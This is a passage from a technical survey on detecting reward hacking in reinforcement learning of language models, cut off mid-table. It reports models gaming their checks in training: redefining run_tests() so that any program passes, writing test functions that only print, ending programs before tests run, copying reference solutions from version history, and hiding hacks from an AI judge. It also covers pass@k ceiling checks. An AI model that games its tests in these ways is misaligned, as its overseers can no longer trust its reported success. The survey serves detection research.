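Raising the number of rollouts per task from 16 to 32 or 64 could also make hacking start earlier, because a larger group is more likely to contain a hack. If a hack has a 0.5% chance of appearing in each rollout, a group of 16 has about an 8% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has about a 27% chance. Teams often add rollouts per task to improve training, and a team that does so between runs should expect an existing flaw to surface sooner.

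Hacking also began earlier when easy tasks came first than under many other orders. *SimHack* suggests that this order leaves the hard tasks for late in training, when few correct rollouts compete with hacks. Prime Intellect's word spread fastest under similar conditions, when the rules were too hard to satisfy.

*SimHack* simulates these effects without running the language model. It stores the probabilities that a rollout on each task will be correct, a hack or neither. At each step it draws rollouts from these probabilities and then updates them. In simplified form, the update multiplies each probability by a learned factor, adds a learned term and rescales the three to sum to one. If the factors never changed and the added terms were zero, the log-odds of any two behaviours would shift by a constant amount per step, which gives the logistic curve. The added terms let a hack on one task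 raise the chance of hacks on tasks where the model has not yet tried one.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on a model several times larger. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average. For comparison, they also estimated each recipe's median onset from five actual runs and checked it against five others, which gave an average error of 23.5%. One recipe, which had a lower learning rate, had zero error under both methods, probably because its runs never reached onset and the researchers assigned such runs the last step of training. Without it, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

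Given the error from five actual runs, a new run that jumps at step 240 may differ only by chance from past runs of the same recipe that typically jumped at step 300. The simulator also found task orders that delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary ones. All its tests used one pool of programming problems, two known flaws and a detector that labelled the hacks, so it doesn't help with an exploit that nobody has identified.

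### Behaviours that spread without earning reward

The Price equation applies to any trait we can score, including traits that the grader does not reward, which Soubki and colleagues call *hitchhikers*. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with another person's suggested answer in the prompt, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Copying suggestions that are right 90% of the time earns a reward of 0.90 without any arithmetic, so reward could rise sharply in such a run even if the verifier has no flaw and the model gains little skill.

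The researchers tracked the spread from the training updates. They sampled answers from one version of the model, calculated the ratio of each answer's probability under the next version to its probability under the sampled version, and took the covariance of that ratio with the trait. The sum of these covariances over training closely matched the directly measured change in the trait. A team with saved checkpoints could do the same for any pattern that a program can recognise, though the estimate needs rollouts that contain the pattern.

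The Price equation has a second term for changes in how a given rollout scores on a trait. This term is zero for traits that depend only on the text, because a sycophantic answer remains sycophantic whichever version of the model produced it. It can be nonzero for traits inside the model, such as a pattern of internal activity.

Rewarding a planted word could also make other words more common. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" rose by 12, because the model switched to adventure stories in which a weekday fits. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such changes, since a forest story can easily include a copper key.

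*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal and more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed it with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and reports testing it in several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework is meant to identify which pressure makes a harmful trait spread, so that developers can change that pressure, and to replace qualitative arguments with numbers. For a reward jump, that means separating how common a behaviour was at the start from how strongly training favoured it.

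Training can make a general behaviour dominant even if it starts out very rare. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training produces reasoning about how to get reward, instead of behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning. When this reasoning started out rarer in the model, training on more diverse tasks could compensate, and the reasoning still came to dominate. One likely reason is that reasoning about the grader can be reinforced on every task, while a specialised skill is reinforced only on the tasks where it applies.

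## Recorded jumps: exploits and real gains

In experiments where researchers could check what the model had learned, some sudden rises in reward came from exploits and others from real skills, and the two can look much alike on a reward curve. In the clearest cases, an exploit took over within about 25 to 100 steps. But a real skill has also appeared abruptly, after 450 steps with reward near zero, and some exploits have spread too slowly to produce a jump.

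### Replacing the tests

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems. Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. If the model's program defined its own run_tests(), that function replaced the real one, so the model could write tests that any program would pass. A rollout earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled.

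In an earlier version of this experiment, the starting model tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of rollouts, or about one rollout in every four batches of 256. Hacking took over in every run after 80 to 100 steps. If the log-odds of hacking rose at a constant rate, that rate was 0.07 to 0.09 per step, about a third of the rate for Prime Intellect's planted words. On held-out problems, 79% of the trained model's answers were hacks. Another 14% were correct programs that still replaced the tests.

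Hacking could more than double the reward. When hacking began, the model was solving about 35% of problems, for an average reward of about 1.55 if all its code compiled. A model that passes every time gets 3.5.

The cause was clear from the rollouts, where some programs defined a test function containing only a return statement. Others printed the test values without comparing them to anything, checked only the easy examples in the problem statement, or tested for the program's own wrong output. All of these programs defined run_tests(), so a simple text search would have found them.

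Wong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the problems and ran each version ten times. On the hardest set, where the starting model solved about 20% of problems, every run without a safeguard ended in hacking. On the easiest set, where it solved 49%, only 60% of runs did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easy runs from 400 steps to 800 changed little. The same flaw led to hacking in some runs but not others, so a run without a jump can still have a flawed verifier.

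In two other environments, the model learned to hack gradually. In one, it answered patients' medical questions, and half of the prompts suggested a wrong diagnosis. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. Even before this training, it sometimes agreed with patients' wrong suggestions. A strategy that is already common starts further along the S-shaped curve, so its growth is less likely to look like a jump.

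### Exploits that fail before they succeed

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, permission to rewrite the test function for LeetCode problems, but never told them to do so. Training went through the same three phases in five runs of each model:

1. In roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but the new tests still contained real checks, and the model's own programs failed them. Reward stayed low.
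2. Between steps 10 and 25, rewriting became less common because it earned so little. The models tried to solve the problems and mostly failed.
3. From about step 25, rewriting returned in a different form. The new test functions printed messages instead of checking anything, so they could not fail, and successful hacks came to dominate the rest of training.

A team that watched only reward would have had little warning before step 25, but counting the rollouts that contained a test function would have shown attempts from the first step.

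Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in the second phase taught the models what a passing answer looks like, which made the later hacks more effective. A simpler possibility is that test functions that only print were rare at the start and needed time to spread. If it spread as fast as the words Prime Intellect planted, a strategy that starts in one rollout in 400 would reach half of all rollouts in 25 steps.

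Their evidence on why hacking returned is stronger. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding correct solutions and never went back to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer, did go back. Wu and Tang then kept the problems the same and capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, trying caps from 50 down to 10. In both models, hacking returned sooner under lower caps. This agrees with the planted-word experiments, in which the hack spread faster when the real task stopped yielding reward.

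Developers have found exploits in their own training runs too. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a reasoning model in training discovered two tricks that worked across its coding tasks. One ended the program before the tests ran, and the other raised an exception that made the testing software skip them. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a report on training coding agents, describes agents that searched a project's version history for the reference solution or downloaded the finished source code from GitHub. The copied code is correct, so a stricter test suite would accept it too, but the shortcut is visible in the commands the agent ran.

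### Hacking without a jump

*Investigating reward hacking*, a report from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to produce reward hacking. EleutherAI wrote roughly 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. For each kind, it built a verifier with that one weakness, and it scored every program a second time with a secure verifier. The difference between the two rewards measured hacking. Each problem contained a hint, disguised as a specification or an error message, from which a model could work out the exploit.

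In runs with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, this difference grew about five times more slowly than reward. EleutherAI tried many variations of the training and found high rates of hacking only when it told the models to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed. These mistakes also count as hacks, but they seldom spread as an exploit does.

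Qwen3-4B, which belongs to the same family as these models, hacked readily in Wong and colleagues' experiments. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models do not easily carry hacking over from one problem to another. To test this, it fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and gave them problems with 13 other exploits. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

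The design of the tasks is another likely reason. The run_tests() loophole worked on every problem, so each success reinforced a trick that would also work on the next one. If EleutherAI's 26 exploits were equally common, each would work on only about 4% of problems.

### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

A well-known report of sudden real learning comes from *DeepSeek-R1*. Partway through an algebra problem, an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote "wait" several times and began to re-check its work, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". "Wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. But a count of ten reflective words, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. The spikes in "wait" began close to step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum rollout length,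 so longer rollouts may explain part of them.

Later studies questioned whether reinforcement learning had created this behaviour. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, on 500 mathematics problems. The base model's answers already contained self-reflection, including the words "wait" and "aha". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflections did not necessarily come with higher accuracy. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found reflection throughout pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. A model given its own incorrect reasoning followed by the word "wait" could recognise its mistake.

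Reinforcement learning can make checking and backtracking more common. In a large training run, *SRPO* (2025) found little of either at first and a gradual increase afterwards. But models can also improve without these habits. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 reinforcement learning runs whose starting models almost never wrote "wait". Scores on a 500-problem mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens in 17 of the 18 runs.

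Kou and colleagues found that the word "wait" usually comes from training data. OLMo-3, an open model with published intermediate versions, wrote it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after a later stage that included written-out reasoning. One reinforcement learning recipe then raised the rate to a peak of 17, but another recipe, starting from the same model, did not raise it. A spike in "wait" is therefore weak evidence of new reasoning ability. The finding that R1-Zero improved on AIME does not depend on the word.

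Longer answers are also weak evidence, because GRPO can lengthen wrong answers by itself. Liu and colleagues point out that the algorithm divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If two wrong rollouts each have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 500 tokens and the other 5,000, each token of the longer rollout gets a tenth of the penalty that each token of the shorter one gets, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

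### Skills that arrive suddenly

The clearest evidence of abrupt real learning comes from tasks that the starting model could not do. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a notation for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the solutions could not have been in the pretraining data. On one type of puzzle, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model found no full solution in 128 attempts per puzzle.

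The model learned nothing from pass/fail rewards alone, because no rollout passed, so Sun and colleagues began by rewarding the share of tests each program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no programs passing every test. After they switched to a pass/fail reward, fewer than 1% of programs passed for about 450 more steps, and then the pass rate climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed rise *grokking*, a term from earlier studies of small networks that memorised their training examples and only much later learned the general rule.

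The method failed on a harder type of puzzle, where the pass rate stayed at zero throughout. Sun and colleagues also tried training the model on related puzzles first. Practice at matching colour patterns led to near-complete success, because the target puzzles also involved finding patterns. Practice on puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers did not help, although they were about equally difficult.

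In a second experiment, the same model had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model trained on six kinds of simulation with a pass/fail reward from the start. The pass rate stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 0.7 near step 200.

The spacing of difficulty in the training tasks helps explain such jumps. As a simplified example, suppose that a problem needs a chain of correct steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It solves about 3% of 5-step problems but only one in a million 20-step problems, so it gets almost no reward signal from the long ones. Practice on short problems might raise its accuracy to 95% per step, which would let it solve 77% of the short problems and 36% of the long ones, even if it had never solved a long one before.

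Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, proved for a simplified language model that large gaps between difficulty levels produce long plateaus followed by jumps, while a smooth range of difficulty produces steady progress. They saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. The proof assumes that a wrong chain of steps almost never reaches the right answer, so it does not cover reward hacking.

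Reward can also climb from near zero because the model recovers an ability that the prompt format had hidden. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on a mathematics benchmark when given only the question, but 0.0% with the prompt template from R1-Zero. A run that uses the template would start near zero, and much of its rise could be the model learning to answer in that format. Kou and colleagues examined several runs, including one that rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and they attribute its low starting score to the template.

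### Which features separate exploits from real gains

| Run | Before the rise | After the rise | Timing | What the rollouts contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B on LeetCode (early version of the environment of Wong and colleagues) | 0.09% tried to replace the tests | 79% hacks on held-out problems | 80 to 100 steps | Test functions that accept anything |
| Phi-4-mini on LeetCode (Wu and Tang) | Many failed attempts to cheat | 99.9% hacks on test problems | From about step 25 | Print statements in place of checks |
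| Qwen 3 with 26 exploits (EleutherAI) | Little hacking | Little hacking | No jump | Many honest programs with bugs |
| Qwen3-4B on Manufactoria (Sun and colleagues) | Under 1% passed | Nearly 100% passed | After about 450 steps | Working programs in a new notation |
| Qwen3-4B on bouncing balls (Sun and colleagues) | Almost none passed | About 70% passed | Near step 200 | Working collision code |

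Neither the speed nor the size of a jump separates the exploits from the real gains. Both include steep rises to a high level, and step counts are hard to compare across studies. For example, Wu and Tang used a learning rate 140 times higher than Sun and colleagues did, so one of their steps could change the model far more.

The size of a jump is more informative when a team can compare it with a run without reward hacking on the same tasks. Wu and Tang trained a second Phi-4-mini without access to the test function, and it solved 15.2% of test problems. At that rate, its average reward would be about 0.96 if all its code compiled, while the hacking model could get nearly 3.5.

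The belief that hacks are shorter than honest solutions rests largely on practitioners' impressions. In Wong and colleagues' environment, a hack adds a test function to the program, so it may well be longer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tests a related idea, that hacking takes less reasoning, using a score that is high when a model can get its answer accepted after only a small part of its reasoning. The score rose sharply along with reward when a small Qwen model began to exploit a planted loophole. In a comparison model that did not hack, the score stayed flat under one training algorithm and fell under GRPO. The score requires written reasoning, so it could not have helped with Wong and colleagues' runs, in which the model answered without any.

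A simultaneous rise on unrelated tasks is suspicious because an exploit of shared testing software can work on all of them at once. This sign is also based mostly on impression, and there are exceptions among both hacks and real gains. EleutherAI's exploits each worked on only one kind of problem, so any rise would have been uneven. The bouncing-ball model made a real gain, reaching an average pass rate of 0.7 on six kinds of simulation, which requires a rise on most of them. They rose together because they share the code for handling collisions. A simultaneous rise is stronger evidence of hacking when the tasks have only the testing software in common.

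Checking whether a gain carries over to new tasks has better experimental support. The bouncing-ball model solved 50 to 75% of simulations somewhat harder than those in training, but under 10% of the hardest. It also solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined two skills it had practised separately, while the starting model solved almost none. It failed on simulations that required a new idea, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly. So a real gain can fail to transfer when the new tasks are too different.

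Hacks carry over to new tasks that have a similar weakness. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on their arithmetic puzzle and then tested them on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. The share of passing solutions that cheated rose in every model, to as much as 41%. Wong and colleagues guard against a narrower version of this problem by renaming the test function during evaluation, so that a model that has merely learned to write run_tests() in every answer would gain nothing.

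New tasks therefore separate the two groups only when the loophole is closed. Without access to the test function, Wu and Tang's hacking Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of LeetCode test problems, compared with 15.2% for the honestly trained model. The hacking model scored 57.3% on HumanEval, compared with 68.2% for the honest one, and 48.2% compared with 52.4% on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. A team that measured only HumanEval and MBPP would have seen modest losses and could have missed how little the model could still do on its training tasks.

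Reading rollouts identified the cause in most of these cases, but looking for signs of intent can mislead. In a follow-up experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on examples of exploits and searched its reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". Early in training, the reasoning for 62.5% of 56 successful exploits contained no such word, compared with 16.7% of 192 later on. The early exploits looked accidental, because ordinary reasoning happened to lead to code that exploited the verifier. EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, so the pattern may differ under reinforcement learning.

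Using an AI judge to do the reading introduces errors of its own. When Kou and colleagues compared an AI judge with human readers on how often models revised their reasoning, the judge found the opposite trend. Training against a judge can also make hacks harder to recognise. When Wong and colleagues penalised whatever their judge flagged, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the judge was slightly more likely to miss these hacks.

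## Checking reward against what the starting model could already solve

Before training, a team can measure what share of its tasks the model already solves given many tries, usually with pass@k, the average chance that at least one of k rollouts on a task passes. If reward later climbs far above that share, the model is passing tasks that seemed out of its reach, and the team needs to find out how.

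The check has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the training tasks and keep the list.
2. Have the starting model attempt each task n times, with the prompt template, sampling settings, length limit and verifier that the run will use.
3. Count the accepted rollouts on each task and compute pass@k.
4. During training, compare the average reward on those same tasks with pass@k.

Pass@1 is the average reward before training. Suppose the model passes nine times in ten on 15% of tasks, one time in six on another 40%, and never on the remaining 45%. Then pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@64 is 0.55. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the reward can reach at most 0.55, when the model always passes the first two groups. This is why people treat pass@k at a large k as a ceiling on reward earned without hacking.

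### Estimating pass@k

If the model's true success rate on a task is p, then pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The team doesn't know p, and putting the observed success rate in its place gives a biased answer, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows with simulations. The standard estimator avoids the bias:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of rollouts on the task, c is the number that passed, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives the share of possible sets of k rollouts that contain at least one success. If one rollout in 64 passed, pass@16 is 0.25, because a random 16 of the 64 include the successful one a quarter of the time. The biased method gives 0.22.

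The estimator needs at least k rollouts per task. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) predicts pass@k beyond that by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success rates across tasks. It also takes more samples from the hardest tasks, because tasks with success rates near zero determine how pass@k grows at large k. A beta distribution gives every task some chance of success, so the predicted pass@k keeps rising towards 1 as k grows, and no particular k gives a final ceiling.

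### Evidence for a ceiling

A ceiling is plausible because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal version of this argument by Davis and Recht, who conclude that no algorithm of this kind can make progress if the starting model cannot produce any correct answers.

The best-known experiments on the question compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the trained models did better on a single attempt. But once k reached the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and overtook them. In one run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition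 problems and measured both quantities on those same problems:

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The model's success rate on a single attempt more than quadrupled during training, but it still finished 25 points below the starting model's pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@256 fell by about three points. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the starting version of a similar model solved 23 within the attempts allowed, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

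*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems (school-level word problems) that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each.

### Gains beyond the ceiling

The clearest exception is the robot-sorting puzzle of Sun and colleagues from the previous section. The starting model failed all 128 attempts on each of 100 test puzzles, or 12,800 attempts in total, which would put its average success rate below about 0.02%. But training began with partial credit, and pass@k under a pass/fail verifier does not limit what a model can learn from partial credit.

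Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test for ordinary pass/fail training in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 epochs (passes through the training set) and tested it on three harder sets it had not trained on. The starting model had failed all 256 attempts on each of 265 test problems. After two epochs, it solved 70 of these at least once in 256 attempts.

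Some of these gains are noise. If a problem's success rate had not changed and the two rounds of 256 attempts produced one success between them, that success would fall in the second round half the time. Only 27 of the 70 problems had two or more successes, and three had five or more. Five successes in the second round and none in the first would happen by chance about 3% of the time. So training made some problems solvable, but fewer than 70. By epoch 20 the number of gains had fallen to 38, while the model had lost 152 of the 711 problems it could solve at the start.

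Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, had earlier suggested that training first narrows what a model can solve and later widens it. In their analysis, the expected push on each answer is proportional to how often the model already chooses it. Common successful answers therefore become more likely first, while a rare but better answer hardly changes. Once the common answer nears saturation, its growth slows, and the rare answer can overtake it if the model happens to sample it. They showed this sequence in a toy problem with three possible answers.

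The toy problem assumes that the better answer starts with a small probability, so it explains how a model learns to reliably solve a task it rarely solved before, but not how it solves a task it had no chance of solving. The run by Chen and colleagues also fits this explanation poorly, because the gains came early and then shrank, although 20 epochs may have been too short to reach the second stage. Yao and colleagues found that the training method matters. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, both the starting model and a GRPO-trained one had a pass@256 of 46.7%, but a variant of GRPO that learned only from below-average rollouts reached 66.7%, or six more problems.

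Chen and colleagues found something similar when they updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. Its pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Their method gives wrong answers a reward of −1, so it can push the model away from them even when no rollout succeeds. GRPO would have skipped these problems.

Part of the dispute is about measurement. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) re-examined nine public models for evidence of both an early lead for the trained model and a later loss to its starting model. At ordinary length limits, only one model met this standard, and only narrowly. On a new set of 1,060 competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, two models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind, but the evidence didn't support a loss for two models with 7 billion.

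Yang also found that problems of equal starting difficulty can have very different solve rates after training. A starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other.

Models that use tools may be less constrained by what the starting model could already solve. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained agent's lead over the starting model grew with more attempts, the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. The gains came mostly from better use of the information the agent retrieved.

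### How hard the ceiling is

The ceiling check compares the trained model's success on one attempt with the starting model's success in many. To push reward above the ceiling, a model has to solve previously unsolved tasks reliably, which is much harder than solving them once. A task that the model passes once in 256 attempts has an average reward of 0.004. Even if all 70 gains in the experiment by Chen and colleagues had been real, most would have added almost nothing to average reward.

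Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, grouped training questions by how often a small Qwen model solved them in 256 attempts before reinforcement learning. After training, the model's average success rate had risen by half a percentage point on questions it had never solved and by 36.6 points on questions it had solved 65 to 128 times.

Kim and colleagues also found that training does more than repeat old solutions. Fine-tuning the starting model on its own correct answers raised its test accuracy from 62.6% to 63.4%, while fine-tuning it on the trained model's answers raised it to 74.2%, about the same as the trained model's. Yet accuracy hardly improved on questions the starting model had not solved before.

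A run can therefore exceed the ceiling without reward hacking, but such runs seldom come near it when rewards are pass/fail and the tasks are ordinary mathematics or coding. An excess of a few points over pass@256 means little, while an excess of 20 or 30 points would be unusual and worth investigating. The same excess is weaker evidence of reward hacking if the run used partial credit, if the model is an agent with tools, or if practice on easier tasks could have taught a skill that the harder ones need. These studies examined what reinforcement learning can teach, and none of them measured how often runs exceed the ceiling with reward hacking compared with without it.

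### A worked check

Suppose the starting model has a pass@1 of 0.20 and a pass@64 of 0.55, and training reward on the same tasks reaches 0.85. The tasks that the model could already solve can contribute at most 0.55, so the other 45% of tasks must contribute at least 0.30, which requires a pass rate of at least 67% on them. Several things could fill that gap:

| What could fill the gap | Why pass@64 did not include it | What to do |
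|---|---|---|
| Rare solutions | 64 attempts were too few to find them | Sample the unsolved tasks more |
| New ability | Training taught a method that the model lacked | Test on held-out tasks with a strict grader |
| Hacks | The starting model rarely or never found the exploit | Audit accepted rollouts on formerly unsolved tasks |
| Memorised answers | The model has now trained on these tasks many times | Compare with reward on held-out tasks |
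| Mismatched settings | A shorter length limit or different prompt hid correct answers | Repeat the measurement with the run's settings |

A beta distribution that matches the two starting figures gives a pass@256 of about 0.63 and a pass@1,024 of about 0.70. Pass@k does not reach 0.85 until k is well over 100,000. Rare solutions might therefore explain 0.08 to 0.15 of the 0.30 gap, but probably not all of it.

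The length limit can greatly affect the measured ceiling. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one of Yang's starting models ran out of room on 30.6% of its attempts, and nearly all of these count as failures even if the model was on its way to a solution. At 32,000 tokens, the figure was 5.6%. A team that measures the ceiling with a short limit and trains with a long one will see reward exceed the ceiling simply because the limits differ.

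A model that memorises answers usually scores higher on training tasks than on held-out ones. In the run by Chen and colleagues, the success rate on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1% after epoch 5, while accuracy on validation problems stayed at about 72%.

Reward hacking is a particular danger on tasks the starting model could not solve, because no correct rollouts earn reward there. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write programs for graphics processors, reports that smaller models in early experiments often called the existing reference implementation instead of writing their own. The project switched to a more capable starting model to prevent this.

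Even if the ceiling were exact, the gap of 0.30 would be only a minimum for the hack rate, because the model may also hack tasks it could already solve. The hack rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.85. For the same reason, a run whose reward stays below the ceiling may still include hacking.

### Two errors in the ceiling itself

**Failures only bound the success rate.** If a model fails all 64 attempts at a task, its true success rate on that task, p, could still be as high as 4.6%. At that rate, 64 failures in a row would have a 5% chance, from (1 − p)⁶⁴ = 0.05. After 256 failures, the bound is about 1.2%, the figure that Kim and colleagues use. If the true rate is 1%, the model has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so the team would wrongly count more than half of such tasks as out of reach. Training could still find a solution to many of them, because 16 attempts on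 each of ten visits to such a task give an 80% chance of at least one success.

**The ceiling may already include hacks.** The verifier used in training also scores the starting model's rollouts, so a hack that passes counts as a solve. If the model produces a working hack in 0.5% of rollouts, the chance of at least one in k attempts is 1 − 0.995ᵏ, which is 0.27 for 64 attempts, 0.72 for 256 and 0.99 for 1,024.

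In the worked example, if such a hack works equally well on every task, 64 samples would include a hack on 27% of the tasks the model didn't solve honestly. This would raise the measured pass@64 from an honest 0.38 to 0.55. At k = 256, an honest 0.60 would be measured as 0.89. A training reward of 0.85 would then be below the measured ceiling, so the check would not flag it even if most of the reward came from hacks.

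Starting models can already produce hacks. In the HumanEval test by Khalifa and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated in 4% of its passing solutions before their training. Even the 0.09% of rollouts that tried to replace the tests in the LeetCode experiments would matter at large k. If all those attempts had worked and been spread evenly over the problems, the starting model would have hacked about 21% of the problems at least once in 256 tries per problem.

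### Choosing k and auditing the successes

Raising k reduces the first error and increases the second. A reasonable starting value is the number of rollouts each task will get during training, because a solution too rare to turn up in that many attempts is unlikely to be reinforced. Yue and colleagues used 128 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem, so over 450 steps their model made about 230 attempts at each of its 2,000 training problems, which is close to their choice of k = 256. For a run with 16 rollouts per task in each of four passes, the starting value would be k = 64.

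Easy tasks need a smaller k or a different check. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that a one-billion-parameter model started with a pass@256 of 94.5% on GSM8K and a first-try accuracy of 58.0%. Reward can hardly exceed a ceiling that high, whatever the model has learned. A plot of pass@k for every k from 1 to n shows this problem and whether the curve is still rising steeply at the chosen k.

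Once n is large enough, adding tasks helps more than adding attempts. Yang compared two ways of dividing about a million rollouts between problems and attempts to detect a difference between two models. The test would detect the difference 88% of the time with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts per model on each, but only 49% of the time with 1,000 problems and 512 attempts. More tasks also make a single ceiling estimate more precise. A pass@64 of 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.035 with 200 tasks and about 0.016 with 1,000.

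Sampling 1,000 tasks 64 times each takes 64,000 rollouts, as many as 125 training steps of 512 rollouts each. A team can sample every task 64 times and then give 192 more attempts only to the tasks with no success. In the worked example, this takes about 150,000 rollouts instead of the 256,000 needed to sample every task 256 times.

Auditing matters most for tasks that the model solved only once or twice. A task with 40 successes in 64 attempts would probably count as solvable even if a few were hacks, but a task with a single success depends entirely on that rollout. Yue and colleagues manually audited problems where the model's accuracy was above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, the starting model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one rollout contained correct reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, it had solved seven, and five of the six clear cases passed the same check. Some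 of the successes used to set a ceiling are therefore lucky guesses, even when the model hasn't deliberately exploited the grader.

After the audit, a task counts as solvable only if at least one accepted rollout is correct. Suppose 550 of the 1,000 tasks had at least one success, 120 of those had only one or two, and the audit finds that for 50 of the 120, every success was a hack or a guess. The ceiling then falls from 0.55 to 0.50. The audit may also find an exploit that the team can fix before training begins.

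Tasks with no successes also need checking, because a broken test environment rejects every rollout and makes the ceiling too low. Besides the AI judges for unsolved tasks, the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes judges that checked whether passing solutions had exploited gaps in the tests.

If reward still ends far above the audited ceiling, the most informative rollouts are the accepted ones on tasks the starting model never solved. If half of these are hacks, a random sample of ten will contain no hacks only about one time in a thousand.

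## Fitting an expected learning curve

Pass@k on the starting model limits how high reward should end up, but not how quickly it should get there. If the ceiling is 0.55 and reward reaches 0.50 by step 40, the run passes the ceiling check even if similar runs needed 1,000 steps to get that far. To catch this, a team needs an expected learning curve, which is a formula for the expected pass rate at each point in training, fitted to runs the team trusts or to an early stretch of the same run. The size of the anomaly is the gap between the observed pass rate and the curve.

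### The sigmoid law

Khatri and colleagues model the pass rate R after an amount of compute C as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

They measure compute in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour). The formula has four parameters:

- R₀ is the pass rate before training.
- A is the asymptote, the level that the pass rate approaches if training continues indefinitely.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
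- B is the steepness. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81 times as much compute if B is 1, and 9 times as much if B is 2.

Suppose a team has found R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.65 and C_mid = 2,000 for its recipe. The table gives the expected pass rates for two values of B.

| GPU-hours | Expected pass rate if B = 1 | Expected pass rate if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
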